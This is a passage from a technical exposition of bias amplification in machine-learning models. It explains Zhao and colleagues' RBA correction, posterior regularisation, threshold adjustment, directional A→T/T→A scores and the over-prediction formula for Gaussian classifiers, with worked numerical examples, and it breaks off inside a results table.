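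A rule like this applies to the whole set of images, so no single prediction can satisfy or break it. The model normally finds the highest-scoring description for each image separately. RBA instead looks for the set of descriptions with the highest total score among those that satisfy the rules for every activity. Solving this exactly for thousands of linked images would be very hard, so RBA uses an approximation called Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each strict rule with an adjustable penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier.

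The first few steps are easy to follow with round numbers. Suppose the model labels 100 images as cooking, with 84 women and 16 men. The rule that men must make up at least 28% can be written as

0.28 × women − 0.72 × men ≤ 0.

Here the left side is 0.28 × 84 − 0.72 × 16 = 12, which is the number of cooks whose label would have to change from "woman" to "man" to satisfy the rule.

The multiplier for this rule starts at zero. After each round, the algorithm adds the violation times a step size, which Zhao and colleagues set at 0.1. A violation of 12 therefore raises the multiplier to 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

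The algorithm then goes through the images again, one at a time, with adjusted scores. "Woman cooking" loses 0.28 × 1.2 and "man cooking" gains 0.72 × 1.2, a shift of 1.2 towards "man". The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a difference of 1.2 corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1. If the choice is only between these two descriptions, the algorithm now outputs "man" wherever the model had given "woman" less than about a 77% probability.

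Next, the algorithm counts the women and men again. It raises the multiplier further if there are still too few men, and lowers it, though never below zero, if there are more than the rule requires. It repeats this until the predictions satisfy all the rules or it has completed 100 rounds. If the process settles with every rule satisfied, the solution is guaranteed to be the best one available, but Zhao and colleagues found this hard to achieve in practice.

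The table shows their results before and after the correction. "Outside the margin" is the number of activities or objects that broke the five-point rule. Accuracy for imSitu is the percentage of roles filled correctly with the right activity, and accuracy for COCO is average precision over the objects, also given as a percentage.

| Images | Outside the margin | Mean amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
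| imSitu, development | 154 → 107 | 0.050 → 0.024 | 24.07 → 23.97 |
| imSitu, test | 149 → 102 | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.14 → 24.01 |
| COCO, development | 40 → 24 | 0.032 → 0.022 | 45.27 → 45.19 |
| COCO, test | 38 → 16 | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.40 → 45.38 |

In their published abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that the correction removed 40.5% of the mean amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects on the test sets. The abstract on a university web page for the paper has 44.9% and 33.3% instead, which do not match the table.

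The correction reduced accuracy very little, but the accuracy measures are not very sensitive to errors about gender. An imSitu description has between three and four roles on average, and the agent is only one of them. The COCO measure is an average over object categories, so swapping "man" for "woman" affects it only if the predicted objects also change. The figures therefore show that the correction did little harm to recognition in general, but not whether it made the gender labels more accurate.

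More than half of the amplification remained on both test sets, and 102 of the 212 activities were still outside the margin. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, short of the 28% minimum. The margin itself allowed some of the remaining amplification, since a model could stay within it and still amplify every activity by five points. The method was also less effective for activities with little skew in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias in these cases comes from the appearance of the images. The penalties do not account for appearance, because they change the scores for "man cooking" and "woman cooking" by amounts that are the same in every image.

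RBA never uses the true labels of the test images. Like the co-occurrence score, it assumes that the shares of women and men are about the same in the test images as in training. On photographs from restaurant kitchens where 75% of the cooks were men, it would push the predictions towards 33% men and change correct labels to wrong ones. The same problem would arise with VQA-CP.

The method also needs a large batch of images to estimate the shares, and Zhao and colleagues used the entire test set each time. A program that labels photographs one by one as people upload them could not use the method in this form.

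### Later tests of the correction

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared RBA with other methods on an artificial problem whose skew they controlled. They took small pictures of ten kinds of object and converted some to greyscale. In training, five kinds were 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale. The test set contained every picture in both forms, so whether a picture was in colour gave no clue to the object.

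An ordinary classifier still relied on whether a picture was in colour or greyscale. It was right on 89% of colour test pictures, while a classifier trained only on greyscale pictures was right on 93%. To measure bias, the researchers split the predictions of each kind of object into those made for colour pictures and those made for greyscale ones. They subtracted one half from the larger share and averaged the results across all kinds of object, so a score of zero means an even split.

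| Method | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.074 | 88.5% |
| RBA | 0.054 | 88.6% |
| Rescaled probabilities | 0.040 | 90.3% |
| Domain-independent training | 0.004 | 92.0% |

RBA reduced the bias somewhat without reducing accuracy, much as in 2017, but a simpler correction did better. It takes a classifier's probability for each combination of object and colour type, such as "greyscale truck", multiplies it by the combination's expected frequency in the test set, and divides it by the frequency in training. This removes the advantage of a combination that was 19 times as common as another in training but equally common in the test set. This method also requires an assumption about the test frequencies, but it can correct each picture separately. Domain-independent training, the most successful method, uses one classifier for colour pictures and another for greyscale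 pictures, and adds up their scores.

These results only partly held for photographs of people. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang tested the same methods on imSitu and COCO. They trained ResNet-50, the neural network that had supplied the image features for the 2017 COCO model, to predict gender together with the other labels. For imSitu, they kept 361 verbs and added a label for indoors or outdoors. For COCO, they kept 52 objects. On imSitu, RBA changed the co-occurrence score from +2.5 points to −1.4, but average precision fell from 67.1% to 54.7%. On COCO, the uncorrected model scored −0.6, so it showed no amplification on average. RBA raised the score to +3.8 and lowered precision from 53.4% to 50.7%.

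Accuracy therefore fell much more than in 2017, and on COCO the correction introduced the effect it was designed to remove. The models and the selection of labels both differed from those in the original experiments, so the comparison does not show why the results differed. Domain-independent training, in a version that receives each person's true gender as an input, also gave mixed results. On COCO it left the co-occurrence score close to zero, at +0.4, and raised precision to 56.1%. On imSitu it raised precision to 69.6%, the highest of any method tested, but also raised the score from +2.5 to +10.2 points.

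## The same role-labelling task, measured by predicted probabilities

Zhao and colleagues counted only top predictions, so the amplification they found could have come entirely from having to choose one answer for each image, as in the example of people in heavy coats. Jia and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, checked this by measuring the skew in the predicted probabilities.

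They had reason to expect no amplification there. They used the same kind of model, a conditional random field, and trained it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters to make the training labels as probable as possible. *Training Conditional Random Fields with Natural Gradient Descent* (2015) sets out the standard result that, when this adjustment is complete, the model's predicted averages equal the averages in the training data. Suppose 200 training images are labelled "woman cooking" and 100 are labelled "man cooking". The probabilities of "woman cooking", summed over all the training images, should then be 200, and those of "man cooking" should be 100. Women's share of cooking would be two thirds in both the labels and the probabilities.

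This result holds only for the training images, and only if maximising likelihood is the sole training objective. Jia and colleagues also used regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, and they measured bias on new images. To their surprise, the predicted probabilities also amplified the bias.

### Adding up probabilities instead of counting answers

For an activity *v*, the new measure of men's share is

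*B*(*v*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*v*, man) / Σ [*pᵢ*(*v*, man) + *pᵢ*(*v*, woman)],

where *pᵢ*(*v*, man) is the probability, for image *i*, that the activity is *v* and the agent is a man. Both sums run over all the images. In words, it is the total probability of a man doing the activity, divided by the total probability of a man or a woman doing it. An image can count towards several activities. If the top prediction is "man repairing" but "woman cooking" has a probability of 10%, the image adds 0.1 to the total for women cooking.

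The amplification for the activity is

*A*(*v*) = sgn(*b*\* − 0.5) × [*B*(*v*) − *b*\*],

where *b*\* is men's share in the training labels. The sign function, sgn, is +1 if men were the majority in training and −1 if women were, so a positive result always means that the majority's share has grown. Jia and colleagues averaged this over all activities. If we replace the probabilities with 1 for each top prediction and 0 for everything else, we get the 2017 score.

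An invented example shows how the two measures can differ. Two models process the same three images. For each image, each model's probabilities for a woman cooking and a man cooking add up to 100%. In the training labels, 67% of the cooks were women.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, probability of "woman" | 80% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Model B, probability of "woman" | 89% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
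| Top prediction of either model | woman | woman | woman | 100% |

Model A shows no amplification in its predicted probabilities, while Model B shows 13 points. Both show 33 points in their top predictions, so the 2017 score would be the same for both.

### Amplification in both measures

On imSitu, the majority gender's share was on average 3.2 percentage points higher than in the training labels when measured by probabilities, and 9.7 points higher when measured by top predictions. Men's share differed from its training value by more than five points in 109 activities using probabilities and in 173 using top predictions. Jia and colleagues give these counts as 51.4% and 81.6% in slides for a talk, which implies a total of 212 activities, the same number as in the 2017 experiment.

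The paper describes about half of the activities as showing significant amplification in the probabilities. This probably overstates the result, because the 109 activities it counts include any in which the majority's share fell by more than five points. The positive mean is better evidence, as is a chart in which most activities that leaned towards one gender in training leaned further towards it in the predictions.

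The 0.097 is not directly comparable with the 0.050 that Zhao and colleagues reported for top predictions on their development set, or the 0.042 on their test set. The formula is the same for top predictions, so the difference probably comes from the models. Zhao and colleagues started from a model pretrained on all 504 imSitu activities, and its accuracy was about 24%, compared with 23.2% for the model in the 2020 paper. Jia and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

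Another model trained on imSitu also suggests that the size of the effect varies. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) trained a conditional random field with a different image network on 20,000 of the images. Across activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the labelled agents, women's share was 70% in the data and 90% in the model's predictions. Variation between models doesn't affect the comparison between 0.032 and 0.097, because both figures describe the same model.

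### Posterior regularisation

Jia and colleagues then tried to remove the amplification from the probabilities using posterior regularisation, a method from *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* by Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010). Ganchev and colleagues developed it mainly for training models with few labels. In one of their examples, a program labels the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on, and the expected number of verbs in each sentence must be at least one. Because this rule applies to the probabilities, the program can still give some probability to a labelling without a verb. Ganchev and colleagues noted that the method could also adjust a model's predictions after training, which is how Jia and colleagues used it.

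The first step is to define which probability distributions are acceptable. Here, men's share of each activity, calculated from the probabilities, had to be within a small margin of their share in the training labels. The second step is to find the acceptable distribution *q* closest to the model's own distribution *p*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), which is zero when the two are identical. Finally, the system outputs the most probable description of each image under *q*.

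The closest distribution has a simple form:

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(−*λ*·*φ*(*y*)).

Here *y* is a description of an image, *φ*(*y*) records how much it contributes to breaking each rule, and *λ* contains a weight for each rule. If women's share of cooking is too high, the adjustment divides the odds of "woman cooking" against "man cooking" by *e*^*λ* in every image. For Model B in the example, a weight of 0.69 halves the odds, from 8:1 to 4:1 in the first image and from 3:1 to 1.5:1 in the others. The probabilities of "woman" become 80%, 60% and 60%, the same as Model A's, so "woman" is still the top prediction for all three images.

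In a larger set of images, some top predictions would change, because halving the odds turns "woman" into "man" wherever the model had given "woman" a probability between 50% and 67%. Posterior regularisation, like RBA (the 2017 correction), assumes that women and men have the same shares in the new images as in training. But its rules apply only to the probabilities, not to the counts of top predictions.

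Jia and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 percentage points when searching for the weights, and the usual five points when judging the results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification in probabilities | 0.032 | −0.005 |
| Activities outside the margin in probabilities | 109 | 5 |
| Mean amplification in top predictions | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 23.1% |

The method almost eliminated the average skew in the probabilities, with very little loss of accuracy. The mean of −0.005 is a slight over-correction. The search did not fully succeed, since a distribution that met the stricter margin for every activity would have a mean between −0.001 and 0.001. Amplification in the top predictions fell by only 31%.

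### How much the forced choice explains

Jia and colleagues conclude that skewed probabilities and having to output one answer both contribute to the amplification in top predictions. The 0.032 was measured without choosing a single answer, so having to choose one cannot explain it. Skewed probabilities cannot explain all of the 0.097, because 0.067 remained after the correction removed their average skew.

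Before the correction, amplification was 0.065 higher in the top predictions than in the probabilities. After the correction, 0.067 remained in the top predictions. By either figure, the forced choice accounts for roughly two thirds of the 0.097. It is less certain that skewed probabilities caused the other third, because the correction generally shifts the odds towards the minority gender, which would reduce amplification in the top predictions whatever had caused it.

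Recording only the most probable answer can account for a quite different share of the error elsewhere. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of race or ethnicity in a commercial file of American voters with what 6.4 million voters in North Carolina had reported about themselves. The file's vendor generally records the most probable race or ethnicity for each person. Doing this for everyone gave 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the self-reports. Adding up the vendor's probabilities instead still gave 16.3% too few, so inaccurate probabilities were responsible for more than half of the error, and recording a single answer accounted for the other 11.9 percentage points.

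Dong and colleagues also proved that when the probabilities are well calibrated, the forced choice cannot raise an answer's share by more than the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers. If Model A is calibrated, this average is 43%, and the forced choice raises women's share by 33 points. The imSitu model was often uncertain, so the limit allowed a lot of amplification.

A system can avoid this effect by choosing its answers differently. Drawing each answer at random according to accurate probabilities keeps the skew of the data but makes more answers wrong, as with the random guesser in the heavy-coats example. On the North Carolina voters, random drawing was 77.6% accurate, compared with 84.4% for choosing the most probable answer. Dong and colleagues reached 84.1% by choosing all the labels together, so that the number of people in each group matched the total of the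 probabilities for that group. Accuracy falls only slightly because this method can mostly change the labels of people for whom two answers were almost equally probable. For Model A, it would mean labelling one of the two 60% images "man".

### Why the probabilities are skewed

Jia and colleagues suspect that the probabilities themselves amplified the bias because of overfitting, which happens when a model keeps fitting its training images more closely without getting better at new ones. They plotted accuracy and amplification throughout training and observed that the probabilities became sharper (closer to 0% or 100%) when the model overfitted.

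Sharper probabilities can produce this kind of skew. Suppose overfitting squares Model A's odds of "woman", from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 in the first image and from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1 in the others. The probabilities of "woman" rise from 80%, 60% and 60% to 94%, 69% and 69%. Women's share rises from 67% to 78%, although the images and training labels are the same. If the probabilities went to 0% and 100%, they would be as skewed as the top predictions.

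But the evidence for this explanation is a training curve, which shows only that the changes happened together. Jia and colleagues did not test whether preventing overfitting would prevent the amplification. They call the link a conjecture and name regularisation as another possible cause. In later controlled experiments, Hall and colleagues found only a weak relation between overconfidence and amplification.

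Overfitting may even reduce amplification in some models. Taori and Hashimoto discuss evidence that when classifiers fit their training data perfectly, their top predictions on uncertain images can occur at about the same rates as the training labels, as if drawn at random from them. Taori and Hashimoto also deliberately overfitted a small language model, and it produced less repetitive text when searching for a highly probable continuation. These results concern outputs, so overfitting could still have skewed the imSitu model's probabilities.

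The cause of the skew also affects how to divide up the 0.097. Squaring the odds makes Model A's probabilities more skewed but doesn't change any of its top predictions. If the imSitu model's probabilities were skewed only by this kind of sharpening, the skew would have added nothing to the amplification in its top predictions, and the forced choice would account for all of that amplification.

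## COCO predictions re-analysed: decision thresholds and the direction of influence

Jia and colleagues worked on the role-labelling half of the 2017 experiments. Wang and Russakovsky re-analysed the other half, the recognition of objects and gender in COCO photographs. They took the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released and changed the score at which the system outputs "man", which removed almost all of the measured amplification.

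### Matching the number of men

A system that outputs the more probable of two answers uses a decision threshold of 50%. It outputs "man" whenever the probability of "man" is above 50%. If developers raised the threshold to 60%, a person with a 55% probability of being a man would get the label "woman".

The 2017 model labelled the person as a man in 75.6% of the images, but men appeared in only 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold on a separate set of images until the share of men in the predictions matched the share in the data. With this threshold, the co-occurrence score on the test set fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 correction, RBA, which has separate rules for each object, had reduced it only to 0.021.

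A rough calculation shows why one threshold could matter so much. Men were the majority for 87% of the objects. If the general excess of 4.4 percentage points applied equally to every object, it would raise the majority's share for those objects and lower it for the other 13%. The average change would be 4.4 × (0.87 − 0.13) = 3.3 points, close to the measured 4.0.

The threshold result suggests that the COCO model mainly exaggerated how common men were overall, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported that it exaggerated the associations between gender and particular objects. Exaggerating how common an answer is still counts as bias amplification, as in the example of people in heavy coats.

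The original measurement still correctly describes the model's outputs, since anyone using the default threshold would have got too many men. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the analysis for imSitu, where the model chooses between whole descriptions and has no single gender threshold to adjust. On COCO, an average of 0.001 could hide rises and falls for individual objects. Women's share of knives, forks and spoons had risen in the 2017 predictions, which a general excess of men cannot explain. When Wang and Russakovsky later trained a new model on COCO and matched its thresholds to the data in the same way, the model scored 0.010 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.014).

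Thresholds had a similar effect on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes such as "wavy hair". In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) studied networks before and after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to make it faster. They compared a group's share of the faces predicted to have an attribute with its share of the faces labelled as having it. Before pruning, the networks predicted the less common value of each attribute only 90% as often as it occurred, on average. Setting one threshold per attribute, the same for every group, so that predictions matched the true frequencies almost eliminated the amplification, even in networks that had lost 90% of their weights.

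Amplification was also greater when the predicted label frequencies were less accurate. A network trained on all 40 attributes gave the less common answer for "oval face" 84% as often as it should have and amplified the association with gender by 4 points, compared with 52% and 15 points for a network trained on that attribute alone. This may be because, when a model outputs a label too rarely, the faces that still get it are those with the highest scores, which come disproportionately from the group associated with the label.

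### Ovens, keyboards and the co-occurrence score

Wang and Russakovsky also found faults in the score. It counts an object as associated with men if men make up more than half of the people pictured with it. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so an object can be counted this way even if it appears with men unusually rarely.

Ovens, for example, are associated with women in the dataset, because men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens but about 71% of the people overall. The score treats ovens as associated with men because men are the majority of the people pictured with them. The model exaggerated the association with women by lowering men's share of the people pictured with ovens by ten points, but the score counted this change as a reduction in bias (−0.10).

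Wang and Russakovsky give a more extreme invented example with two groups, here called men and women. In the data, 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women appear with an oven. A model gets everyone's gender right but predicts an oven for every woman and for no man. Men's share of the oven images falls from 30/50 in the data to 0/30 in the predictions, so the co-occurrence score is −0.6. This would normally indicate a large reduction in bias, although the model has exaggerated the association between women and ovens as far as possible.

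The score also leaves out negative associations. In another of their examples, a label applies to 40 of the 50 people in group A, 10 of the 50 in group B and 20 of the 30 in group C. Only group A has more than a third of the 70 positive labels, so only group A counts toward the score. If a model labels group A correctly, never gives the label to group B and gives it to everyone in group C, then group B loses ten labels and group C gains ten. The score is still zero, because group A still has 40 of the 70 labels.

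Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the 2017 predictions. The model might have predicted keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or labelled women at keyboards as men. The co-occurrence score can't be used to tell these errors apart because it uses predictions for both the object and the gender.

Wang and Russakovsky therefore compared each prediction with the true labels. The model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, below the true 0.32%. In images with keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men, compared with the true 70%. They concluded that the amplification seemed to come from the gender predictions.

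The reported figures do not fully settle why men's share rose. It would also have risen if the model missed an even larger proportion of the keyboards in images of women. Part of the eight-point excess must also come from the model outputting "man" too often in general. Keyboards also had little association with either gender to begin with, since men's share of keyboard images was close to their share of all images.

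### A score for each direction

The directional score examines one prediction at a time and uses the true label for the other. Let *a* be a group, such as women, and *t* a task label, such as "oven". The attribute's influence on the task prediction, written A→T, depends on

Δ(*a*, *t*) = P(predicted *t* | *a*) − P(*t* | *a*).

This is the change in how often the label occurs in images of the group. The task's influence on the attribute prediction, T→A, depends on

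Δ(*a*, *t*) = P(predicted *a* | *t*) − P(*a* | *t*),

which is the change in the group's share of the images that really contain the object. In both cases, the overall score is

(1/(|*A*||*T*|)) Σ *s*(*a*, *t*) × Δ(*a*, *t*),

where |*A*| is the number of groups and |*T*| the number of task labels. The sign *s* is +1 if the group and the label occur together in the training data more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if P(*a*, *t*) > P(*a*)P(*t*). Otherwise it is −1. Reporting more ovens with women and reporting fewer with men therefore both raise the score.

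In the invented example, men and ovens occur together in 30 of 120 images, a proportion of 0.25. If they were unrelated, the proportion would be 0.75 × 0.417 = 0.313. Because 0.25 is lower, the sign for men is −1. The table shows the rest of the A→T calculation.

| Group | Share with an oven, labels | Share with an oven, predictions | Δ | *s* | *s* × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | −1 | +1/3 |
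| Women | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 | +1 | +1/3 |

The average is 0.333, compared with a co-occurrence score of −0.6. The T→A score is zero because the model predicted everyone's gender correctly. In the example with three groups, the A→T score is 0.178 instead of zero.

The sign also distinguishes amplification from an ordinary gap in accuracy. Suppose 30 of 40 women are painting. A model that reports painting for 35 of the 40 and one that reports it for 25 can both be right about 35 women. Comparing accuracy for women and men would not distinguish the two models, but only the first, which reports painting too often, amplifies the association between women and painting.

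Unlike the co-occurrence score, the directional score requires true labels for the test images. Wang and Russakovsky warn against comparing A→T scores with T→A scores. Keyboards occur in only 0.32% of the images of men, so that percentage cannot fall by more than 0.32 points, but men's share of keyboard images can change by tens of points.

### Hiding the people

To test whether the new score could separate the two directions, Wang and Russakovsky hid the people in the COCO images. They trained VGG16, a standard image network, to predict gender and the same 66 objects as in 2017. They trained it separately on the original images, images with a "noisy" mask over each person, and images with a full mask. The table gives the average scores and 95% confidence intervals from five training runs for each version.

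| Score | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| A→T | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| T→A | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

Masking removed most of the visible evidence of gender, so gender had less influence on the object predictions and the A→T score fell. But the model still had to predict a gender for each person, and it relied more on the surrounding objects to do so, which raised the T→A score. The co-occurrence score also rose, which on its own might suggest that masking had made the bias worse overall, even though the A→T score fell.

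The intervals for the two kinds of mask overlap on every score, so the experiment doesn't show that a full mask has a greater effect than a noisy one. For the original images, the A→T interval includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that gender amplified the object predictions on average. There is evidence that objects amplified the gender predictions.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found the same pattern with a different network, ResNet-50. Its T→A score on COCO was 0.022 ± 0.004 and its A→T score was about zero. In a version of COCO with a more even balance of women and men, they found that A→T amplification was greater when the person took up more of the picture (correlation 0.89). This fits the masking result, since gender should influence the object predictions more when it is easier to see.

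The averages conceal large differences between objects. In Wang and Russakovsky's breakdown for the original images, the T→A score was about 27 points for baseball gloves and −13 points for trucks. For cats, it rose from 2 to 20 points when a full mask covered the people.

If most of the amplification is in the gender labels, one remedy is to stop predicting gender. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications need such predictions, and a model that doesn't make them has no T→A amplification. A caption could say "person" instead. Correcting only the gender words can leave or even worsen amplification in the other direction, as they illustrate with captions from the Equalizer model.

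### Differences between training runs

Two training runs of the same network can produce models that are equally accurate but amplify bias by different amounts. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network on CelebA, five times each, on two separate tasks: recognising big noses and recognising young faces. Accuracy varied little between runs, and the networks' ranking by accuracy was consistent. But the intervals for A→T amplification overlapped, so they could not tell which network amplified the bias most. They could detect a difference in amplification when they changed how skewed the training data was.

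They suggest this happens because training normally aims only at accuracy, so it can produce any of several equally accurate models that differ in other ways. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect on a different measure, with accuracy on Asian faces varying about three times as much as overall accuracy between otherwise comparable models. The random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, mattered more than any other setting tested.

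In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of such variation. They trained a small network 50 times under each condition and measured differences in error rates between women and men, mainly in predictions of income. The results changed little between runs when they varied only the network's initial weights, but varying only the order of the training examples changed the results about as much as varying both. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable and depended heavily on the most recent training examples.

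Variation between runs cannot explain the fall from 0.040 to 0.001 on COCO, because both figures come from the same trained model. But the remaining 0.001 applies only to that model, and another run might have given a slightly different result. Reporting a range of results would show this uncertainty. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers from major machine learning conferences and found that 25 reported results without error bars.

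### Combinations of objects

About 79% of COCO images contain more than one kind of labelled object, and a combination can have an association that its parts lack. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang give an example from imSitu, where men are the majority in images of unloading and in images taken indoors, but women are the majority in indoor images of unloading, which often show laundry or dishes.

Scores for single labels can miss amplification in combinations of labels. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang showed this by dividing pictures of handwritten digits into two groups and turning some corner pixels white. Each white corner was equally common in both groups, but some pairs of white corners were not. For one pair, one group's share rose from 80% in the training data to 99% in the model's predictions, but the single-label scores were all zero.

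They therefore proposed a score that covers every combination of labels found in both the training and test data. It averages the size of the change in the majority's share across these combinations, so rises and falls can no longer cancel out.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang then tested the measure on COCO, after duplicating images until each object appeared about equally often with women and men. The average change was 5.5 points for single objects and 21.9 points when they included combinations of objects. They conclude that balancing a dataset one object at a time does not prevent amplification.

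The COCO figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the new score also counts falls in the majority's share as amplification. For the same combinations, the average change was 21.9 points when signs are ignored, but −16.3 points when they are kept. If rises contributed *r* points and falls *f*, then *r* + *f* = 21.9 and *r* − *f* = −16.3, so *r* = 2.8 and *f* = 19.1. About 87% of the total change therefore went against the skew in the training data.

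Rare combinations may explain much of this. If the only training image of a bus with a banana also shows a man, men's share of that combination is 100% and can only stay the same or fall in the predictions, even if the model is perfect. Bus and banana was among the combinations with the largest change, 100 points. By the paper's formula, a change that large means the combination occurred with only one gender in training and only the other in the predictions. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang acknowledge that their score treats rises and falls alike, and suggest reporting the signed changes as well.

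### When there is no correct answer

In the FitBERT test described earlier, Wang and Russakovsky used 20 sentence templates, such as "___ is a new cook", with 32 occupations, and scored the model's predicted probabilities. The sentences had no correct answer. The same outputs scored 0.137 against equal frequencies of "he" and "she" but −0.125 against US labour statistics. Adding "they" as a third option gave a score of 0.091 against equal frequencies.

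Wang and Russakovsky argue that the right comparison depends on how and where people will use the model. Labour statistics might suit a system meant to describe the current workforce, but a model that matched them would repeat the workforce's imbalances.

Later studies of language models have used different baselines. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compares the jobs that models recommend with an equal distribution, while *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares the characters in generated stories with both human stereotypes and US labour statistics. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) also compared stories, written by the language model OLMo 3, with labour statistics. Workers in the stories were women more often than in the statistics, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. But this does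 not show that the model amplified a bias in its training data. In the data used for the first stage of training after the base model, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a difference to explain the result.

Even when true labels exist, matching them may not be fair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They compared two racial groups and found almost no bias amplification at nearly every threshold for "high risk". At every realistic threshold, however, the groups differed greatly in their false positive rates, the proportion of people who did not reoffend that the program had classed as high risk.

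An invented example shows how both results can occur together. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program classes 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, so it shows no amplification. In each group, 60% of those classed as high risk reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 40% in the first group (20 of the 50 people who did not reoffend), but only 10% in the second (8 of 80).

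The labels may also be unfair. Data on reoffending usually comes from arrest records, which partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest. Wang and Russakovsky note that a model with no amplification could be considered unfair because it reproduces the bias in those records.

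## Classifiers simple enough for the skew to be calculated

The networks trained on imSitu and COCO have millions of parameters. Researchers can measure how much these networks amplify a bias, but they can't calculate how much the most accurate possible model would amplify it, so it's hard to tell whether the measured amplification comes from a fault in training. Leino and colleagues avoided this problem by studying much simpler classifiers, for which the best possible predictions are known.

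They measure bias amplification as a class's predicted rate minus its true rate. A single classifier may show amplification by chance, so they call a training method systematically biased only if the difference remains when they average over many training sets.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose a classifier tells two species of bird apart by wing length. Wing lengths in both species follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread, and the curves overlap. Let *D* be the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations. If the species are equally common, the most accurate cutoff is halfway between the averages. It classifies 84% of the birds correctly when *D* is 2, 69% when *D* is 1 and 60% when *D* is 0.5.

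Now suppose that 75% of the birds belong to one species. A bird whose wing length is exactly halfway is three times as likely to belong to the common species, so the best cutoff is closer to the rare species, at the point where the evidence for the rare species is just strong enough to offset the 3 to 1 odds. When *D* is 1, this point lies beyond the rare species' average, and the classifier gets most of the rare birds wrong.

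Leino and colleagues proved a formula for the resulting over-prediction. It also covers classifiers with many features, provided that the features are normally distributed, independent of each other within each class, and equally spread in both classes. *D* is then a distance that combines all the features, called the Mahalanobis distance. If *p* is the true rate of the common class, the amplification is

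*B* = (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × Φ(*β* + *D*/2) − *p* × Φ(*β* − *D*/2),

where *β* = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*, and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

The first term, 1 − *p*, is the true rate of the rare class. The number *β* is how far the cutoff moves from the halfway point because one class is more common, and it grows as *D* shrinks. Φ(*β* + *D*/2) is the proportion of the rare class that the classifier labels correctly, and Φ(*β* − *D*/2) is the proportion of the common class that it wrongly labels as rare. Together, the last two terms give the rate at which the classifier predicts the rare class. The formula therefore measures how much the classifier underpredicts the rare class, which equals how much it overpredicts the common class.

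For the birds with *D* = 1, *β* is −1.10. The classifier correctly labels Φ(−0.60) = 27% of the rare birds and wrongly labels Φ(−1.60) = 5.5% of the common ones as rare. Out of 100 birds, it labels about 18 of the 25 rare birds as common and 4 of the 75 common birds as rare. It therefore predicts the common species 75 + 18 − 4 = 89 times.

The table gives the results for three distances. The last column shows the accuracy if we move the cutoff until the classifier predicts the common species exactly 75% of the time, as Wang and Russakovsky did with the number of men in COCO.

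| *D* | Common species predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy with matched rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 89% | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 75.1% | 68.8% |

Weak evidence therefore makes the classifier over-predict the majority answer. Removing this over-prediction would lower accuracy, because the classifier is already the most accurate one possible. The loss is tiny when the species are easy to tell apart, but more than six points when *D* is 0.5. When *D* is zero, the classifier has no evidence and always gives the majority answer, like the model shown people in heavy coats.

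This kind of over-prediction comes entirely from having to choose one answer. The best classifier's predicted probabilities are calibrated, and those for the common species average exactly 75%, so the formula can't explain the amplification Jia and colleagues found in their model's predicted probabilities. The formula also gives zero over-prediction whenever the two classes are equally common, however much they overlap.

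On four public datasets, Leino and colleagues compared the formula with the results of Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that makes the same assumptions. The fourth column of the table below gives the formula's result for their rounded values of *p* and *D*. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Common class | *D* | Over-prediction by the formula | Measured over-prediction |
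|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 56% | 1.87 | 1 | 4 |
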